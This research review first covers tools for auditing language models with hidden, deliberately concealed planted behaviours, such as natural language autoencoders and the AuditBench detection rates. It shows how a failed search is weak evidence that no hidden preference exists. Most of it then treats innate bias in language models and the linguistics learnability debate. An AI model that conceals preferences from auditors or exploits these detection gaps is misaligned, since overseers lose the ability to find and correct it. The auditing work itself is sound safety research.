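An oracle answers the questions an auditor thinks to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. Their method uses two language models. The first turns an activation vector h into a written description z, and the second, R, turns the description back into a vector. Training minimises the average of

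‖h − R(z)‖²

The tool resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of text in place of the list of active features. Its reconstructions explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. The researchers gave it to automated investigators of the model that Marks and colleagues had built. These investigators found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than investigators with other tools. Unlike earlier investigators, they could do so without the model's training data.

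The descriptions contain false details. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words, and check them by other means. In one check, they took a description suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit", rewrote it to be about a mouse, and added the resulting change to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

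The training objective does not require the descriptions to be true. They start out sensible because both models first train on summaries written by Claude. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that when the initial descriptions were entirely implausible, the trained system still reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as usual, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. False sentences can evidently carry the information nearly as well, provided the second model learns what they stand for. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean.

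Anthropic has nevertheless moved towards tools that translate a model's activations into text. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of networks' mechanisms, by splitting them into interpretable parts. This has proved difficult, and the team now prioritises work that could help with safety within about 18 months. It has found translating activations into text more tractable and uses these tools for monitoring, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The work is urgent partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less text to check.

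### Planted preferences and preferences formed in training

A preference added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to find. In 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues showed that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Using simple methods, they could often tell from these traces what the training data was about. Karvonen and colleagues tried to weaken such traces in several of their models by mixing ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data, but they still describe their tests as simplified.

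Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original can also narrow the search in the weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each hidden unit before and after fine-tuning, and found units behind several kinds of planted behaviour, including preferences acquired by subliminal learning.

For a preference that formed gradually during pretraining, the natural comparison is with earlier versions of the same network. But nearly everything the network knows also formed during that time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the preference. AuditBench offers little help because investigators get no credit for discovering innate tendencies, meaning those Llama already had before fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove these tendencies, so they are a distraction in the benchmark.

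The hidden behaviours in AuditBench also concern what a model does in conversation, not how it encodes information. An investigator can find out that a model favours Russia by asking it about foreign policy. A preference for syntax trees over word order may appear only after further training, which none of these investigators tried.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden preference, and a search finds such preferences 58 per cent of the time, the rate for the best tool in AuditBench. The search succeeds on 58 of the 100 and misses 42. If it also correctly finds nothing in the other 900, there are 942 empty results, and 42 of them, or 4.5 per cent, come from models with a hidden preference. In general, if p is the probability of a hidden preference before the search and d is the detection rate, the probability after an empty result is

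p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The table applies this formula to three detection rates from AuditBench.

| Detection rate | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% (average tool, hardest models) | 8.0% | 43.8% |
| 58.0% (best tool, all models) | 4.5% | 29.6% |
| 86.6% (best tool, document-trained models with weaker concealment) | 1.5% | 11.8% |

On the hardest models, a failed search is very weak evidence that there is no hidden preference. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because AuditBench counts a run as a success if one of ten guesses is right, and a real auditor would still have to work out which one. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the results do not measure how often an investigator would report a preference in a model without one. If such false alarms are common, models without a hidden preference produce fewer empty results,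 which makes an empty result weaker evidence that a model has no hidden preference.

Repeating the search helps only if the failures are independent. Using chat alone, the investigator found the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but the habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. In an extreme case, a tool would always find half of all hidden preferences and never find the other half. One empty result would then lower the probability that a model has a hidden preference from 50 to 33 per cent. Nine more would leave it at 33 per cent, because the first search would have found anything the tool could detect. If each search instead had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding the preference, ten empty results would lower the probability to 0.1 per cent.

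If a tool never detects a certain kind of preference, a search that finds nothing doesn't change the probability that a model has one. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the tool detects that kind of preference. AuditBench reports detection rates for planted behaviours in one family of models, but not for an innate preference for one form of representation.

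## What opacity means for claims about innateness and learning

The difficulty of ruling out an innate preference also matters in the debate about how children learn language. Some cognitive scientists argue that language models learned grammar without any innate knowledge of it, so a child could too. The argument works only if the models had no such knowledge before training, and nobody can check this just by reading their weights.

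### The learnability argument

The argument targets a case for innate grammar known as the poverty of the stimulus. On this view, children could learn certain rules from experience alone only if they heard certain kinds of sentence. Proponents say children rarely or never hear those sentences, so something innate must help them learn the rules. The rule for forming English questions is a standard example.

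Steven Piantadosi argued against this reasoning in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023). In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) identify two claims behind his argument: that language models succeed although their architecture is "relatively unconstrained", and that methods for training them on very small datasets "will inevitably improve". If both are true, a relatively unconstrained learner can learn a language from little data.

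Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman worked out a more careful version in 2022, which Gabe Dupre explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* (2026). It relies on ablation experiments, in which researchers remove from the training data the very sentences that a nativist considers necessary. If a model learns the rule anyway, those sentences were not necessary. To apply this to children, one needs three premises:

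1. The model's training data contained no more relevant evidence than a child gets.
2. The model had no other advantage over a child, and in particular no built-in bias towards the rule.
3. After training, the model knows the rule in the sense in which speakers know it.

Even then, the experiment shows only that some learner could acquire the rule this way, not that children do.

Large commercial models clearly do not satisfy the premise about data. Dupre cites an estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. At 5 million a year, a ten-year-old has heard 50 million words, and a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has seen about 200,000 times as much text. Researchers therefore train small models on 10 or 100 million words in a yearly competition called BabyLM. Kodner and colleagues object that even 100 million is too many, because children learning English use many of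 the tested constructions by the age of three or four.

On this smaller scale, ablation can work well. In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a training set and found that models still learned this construction better than scrambled versions of it. Removing related phrases such as "a few days" made the models worse at learning it, which suggests they had generalised from those phrases. But a learner can generalise this way only if it treats "a few days" as relevant to "a beautiful five days", and the experiment does not explain why the models did.

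The premise about knowledge is harder to settle. Dupre stresses that the poverty of the stimulus concerns what speakers know about their language (their competence), not only what they say (their performance). He doubts that language models acquire a human grammar, because they learn from text that also reflects people's beliefs, purposes and other influences, and the most compact summary of that text need not contain a linguist's grammar as a separate part. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, answer that linguists can observe only performance in people too, and could infer a network's competence from it as they do for people. This is a fair methodological point, but the inference still needs evidence that rules out other ways to produce the same behaviour.

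Opacity most weakens the premise that the model had no relevant bias. Researchers can count the words in a training set and search it for a construction, but they have no comparable way to search a model for biases. Dupre notes that even if engineers don't deliberately build a grammar into a model that large, it can still contain an implicit preference.

### When nobody knows of a bias

Rawski and Heinz raised this objection in their 2019 reply to Pater. Kodner and colleagues paraphrase it as "Ignorance of bias does not imply absence of bias." They add that engineers would hardly keep adjusting layers and gates if these made no difference to learning. They also cite Kharitonov and Chaabouni's finding that some architectures learned a hierarchical rule and others a linear one from the same few examples.

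A simple case of the no-free-lunch theorems also gives a general reason to expect a bias. Suppose a learner has seen the answers to some yes/no questions and has to guess the answers to m others. Those answers could form 2ᵐ patterns, and each answer is "yes" in exactly half of them. Whatever the learner guesses, it will be right half the time on average over all the patterns. A learner that does better on real problems must have preferences that suit those problems.

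Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) argue in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that the no-free-lunch theorems treat a learning algorithm as driven by data alone, so any bias must be part of the algorithm itself. But many standard algorithms also require someone to supply a model for each application, and that model represents a bias. For neural networks, this suggests asking about the bias of gradient descent with a particular architecture rather than gradient descent in general.

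The objection therefore defeats the claim that language models needed no bias, but it does not show that their bias has anything to do with language. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that networks prefer simple patterns and that real-world data are unusually simple. They found that architectures designed for one domain, such as vision, could compress data from seemingly unrelated domains. If a preference for simplicity is enough to explain how language models learn grammar, the nativist has found a hidden bias in them but no evidence of built-in grammar.

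This preference also shows how a bias can go unnoticed. Engineers adopted the ReLU, which only turns negative numbers into zeros, because it made deep networks easier to train, but it also influenced what those networks learned. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build on evidence that the preference for simple functions comes from the ReLU. They meta-learned replacements for it that favour more complex functions and work better on some tasks.

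### How much could be hidden

Before pretraining, a language model's weights are random numbers. If a grammar needed 1,000 particular weights to have the right sign, a random draw would get them all right about once in 10³⁰¹ tries. The true odds are better, since many sets of weights compute the same function. But a grammar that arose by chance in one draw would not recur in the next. If 50 networks with different random weights all learn the same rule, the cause must be something they share. Their random weights share little beyond their typical size in each layer, which can't encode a detailed grammar.

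This reasoning can fail for a single network, because its success may depend on its particular random starting weights. Qin and colleagues found that networks trained on the same mixture of sentences could end up following opposite rules, so a possibility proof should report how many runs succeeded. The reasoning also fails for a model that starts from pretrained or meta-learned weights, as McCoy and Griffiths's networks did.

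The architecture and learning rule are not random, so a bias in them would affect every training run. But the amount of bias they can contain is limited. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a public program for training a GPT-2-style model, defines the model in about 300 lines of code and trains it with about 300 more (plus a general-purpose library). None of those lines refers to nouns or clauses. Engineers might have unintentionally introduced a linguistic bias by keeping the designs that worked best on text. But if the list of designs was fixed beforehand, picking the best of N adds at most log₂ N bits of information about language, which is about 10 bits for a thousand designs and 20 bits for a million. Engineers also invent designs with language in mind, so the real figure could be higher.

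Twenty bits cannot specify a Universal Grammar with dozens of detailed principles, but they could easily specify a general leaning towards nested structure, which may be all a nativist needs. In his later work, Chomsky reduced much of the innate part of syntax to a single operation, Merge, which combines two items into a set. Merging "the" and "keys" gives {the, keys}, and merging the result with "lost" gives {lost, {the, keys}}, which is a small tree. Merge takes one line to define, so it could fit into an architecture. Dupre raises the possibility that transformers have a bias towards nested structure, because their attention mechanism is designed to find dependencies between non-adjacent words. The answer from random weights cannot exclude this. Excluding it requires tests on ambiguous data, which have not found a consistent preference for hierarchy in ordinary networks.

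### Kinds of innateness

In *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), Jeffrey Elman and colleagues used neural networks to examine what "innate" could mean in a brain. They made a similar distinction, among three things that could be innate.

| What is innate | In a brain | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | The fine pattern of connections between cells | The initial weights |
| Architecture | Types of cell, layers, links between regions | Activation function, learning algorithm, layers and their connections |
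| Timing | When cells divide and connections grow or die back | When the network grows or receives certain examples |

They thought that innate representations were rare in the cortex, and that architecture and timing could explain much of what people call innate. A language model that starts from random weights has no innate representations of grammar, so its success is most directly evidence against the view that children have them. It is much weaker evidence against the view that the innate bias lies in architecture or timing, because the model also has an architecture and a training schedule.

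Many empiricists can accept innate architecture too. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that empiricists such as Locke and Hume accepted innate general faculties, including memory, imagination and attention, and denied only innate ideas about particular subjects. By this standard, a hidden bias in a language model matters to the debate only if it is specific to language. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Buckner warn the other side that it is a fallacy to conclude that a model lacks a capacity because one can describe its workings in humbler terms, such as "it only predicts the next word".

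Researchers who want language models to inform linguistics would like the models' preferences to resemble human ones, but the learnability argument requires models without the innate linguistic biases that nativists attribute to children. Dupre sees one way to satisfy both demands, which is to show that models favour human languages because of general limits on recognising patterns and compressing information, rather than linguistic biases. If *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* is right that models often learn impossible languages as easily as human ones, the premise that models lack linguistic biases is safer, but the models are less like children.

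### Hard and soft constraints

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) began the most recent round of this debate with *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with 25 commentaries. They think linguists were wrong to assume that a learner's bias has to come from restrictions on which grammars it can consider. In their view, language models "open up the range of (possibly innate) inductive biases" to look for in people.

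A hard constraint gives a hypothesis a starting probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can change. A soft constraint gives it a low starting probability, which evidence can raise. For example, ten independent sentences, each twice as likely under one grammar as under its rival, multiply the first grammar's odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, raising odds of 1:1,000 to roughly even.

Kodner and colleagues had argued that learning with limited time and data requires a restricted set of hypotheses. Statistical learning theory shows how a soft constraint can take the place of a restriction. Give every hypothesis h a probability P(h) before seeing any data. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

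true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples. Take n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. For a hypothesis with a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the added term is 0.06, so its error on new examples is at most 6 points above its training error. For one with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ the term is 1.86, which is no guarantee at all, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. The learner may consider any hypothesis on the list, but it has a useful guarantee only for the ones it favoured from the start.

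In *You can't be neutral on a moving train*, a commentary printed with Futrell and Mahowald's article, Heinz and Rawski argue that supposedly soft biases depend on a set of "hidden 'hard' biases". The bound above illustrates several, since it assumes a fixed list of hypotheses, examples drawn independently from one source, and errors that cannot exceed a fixed size. They also object that a bias helps only if it matches the problems the learner will face, so it is not enough to say that language is compressible and networks prefer short descriptions.

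Part of their objection concerns what counts as short, and this bears directly on whether a network prefers trees. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest description of x in notation A, and K_B(x) its length in notation B. A standard theorem says that for some constant c and every x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The constant hardly matters for a long text, but it can determine which of two short rules a learner prefers. Suppose notation A has a symbol for nesting, so that the hierarchical question rule takes 10 bits and the linear one takes 15. Notation B has a symbol for counting positions instead, and the lengths are reversed. If each bit halves a rule's probability, a learner that uses A favours the hierarchical rule by 32 to 1, and a learner that uses B favours the linear rule by the same ratio. Both learners simply prefer shorter descriptions. A neural network's architecture plays the same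 role as the notation, because it determines which functions are easy to express. A general preference for simplicity can therefore also be a preference for hierarchical rules.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that Heinz and Rawski use "hard" and "domain-specific" so broadly that the terms apply to every learner. Every learner is limited to hypotheses it can compute, but in large networks these limits turned out to matter less than soft preferences among the hypotheses within them, which surprised even learning theorists. A bias that depends on the architecture is still domain-general in the usual sense if it does not restrict the network to learning language. Futrell and Mahowald propose two such biases that fit properties of real languages. One favours patterns in which words that help to predict each other are close together. The other favours functions whose output rarely flips when one part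 of the input changes, which is why many networks have difficulty learning rules that depend on whether a count is odd or even.

Futrell and Mahowald make the stronger argument about definitions. Transformers also learn to process images and proteins, so calling their biases specific to language would make the term meaningless. But Heinz and Rawski are right that a bias needs to match its task. Futrell and Mahowald do not dispute this, since they think language models succeed because their biases fit language. Neither side can list those biases by inspecting a network. *A promise of LLMs*, another commentary, proposes adding a constraint to a model's architecture or training objective and measuring its effect. This does not require a complete list of the model's biases, because it compares two learners that differ in one known respect.

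### Five claims about one model

People often move from one claim about a network to a stronger one without new evidence. The table separates five claims, where X is an ability and Y is a form of representation.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can do X | Tests on new cases that shortcuts would get wrong |
| It represents X as Y | A reading of the activations that fits Y better than rival forms, and fits better after training than before |
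| It uses Y | Interventions that change the output as Y predicts and its rivals do not |
| It learned Y from the data | Retraining the same learner on different data |
| It was disposed to Y | Training many copies on data that fit several forms equally well, and comparing them with other learners |

A language model that chooses "are" rather than "is" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" may not be using a syntax tree. Futrell and Mahowald report that, on sentences of this kind, GPT-2 gave the correct verb a higher probability in every case with a plural subject and in 79 per cent of cases with a singular one, while people get 85 per cent right. A model that sees only four words at a time, including the verb, could not do this, because "keys" would be out of view. But a model that makes the verb agree with the first noun would get this sentence right. It would fail on "Near the cabinet,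 the keys are", so a good test includes both kinds of sentence.

Claiming that the model represents the sentence as a tree requires solving Dunbar's mapping problem for this case. In sentences where tree position and word order differ, a code based on tree position should fit the activations better than one based on word order. In "The keys to the cabinet", "the cabinet" is part of a larger phrase, and the activations should reflect this in the same way when the whole phrase moves to the end of the sentence. A probe that only identifies the subject would not be enough, since a flat list of labelled words also has a subject.

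Swapping values can test whether the model uses the tree. If it does, replacing the plural value for "keys" with a singular one should change "are" to "is", while changing the number of "cabinet" should not affect the verb. In "The man who lost the keys is here", "keys" belongs to an inner clause, so changing its number should not affect "is". A rule based on the nearest noun predicts that the verb would change with "keys". The earlier cautions about flexible alignment maps also apply here.

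A model that passes all these tests might have learned trees from its data, been disposed towards them from the start, or both. To find out, one would train two kinds of learner many times on each of two kinds of data. The figures below are invented and give the share of runs that end with a tree.

| | Ambiguous data | Data that favour trees |
|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 90% | 100% |
| Learner B | 10% | 100% |

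Learner B's trees depend mostly on the data, because their share rises from 10 to 100 per cent when the data change. Learner A is disposed towards trees, since it usually ends up with them even when the data do not require them. The two learners are indistinguishable in the right-hand column, and a model trained once on ordinary text may well belong there.

Researchers have filled in parts of such a table for small networks. Qin and colleagues' experiments showed that the data matter, but the evidence for a disposition differs between the question and tense tasks. Transformers may have a weak disposition to use trees that appears only with certain objectives and kinds of sentence, but the evidence does not support a general one. Researchers would have to compare transformers with learners that have other architectures to find out where even the weak disposition comes from.
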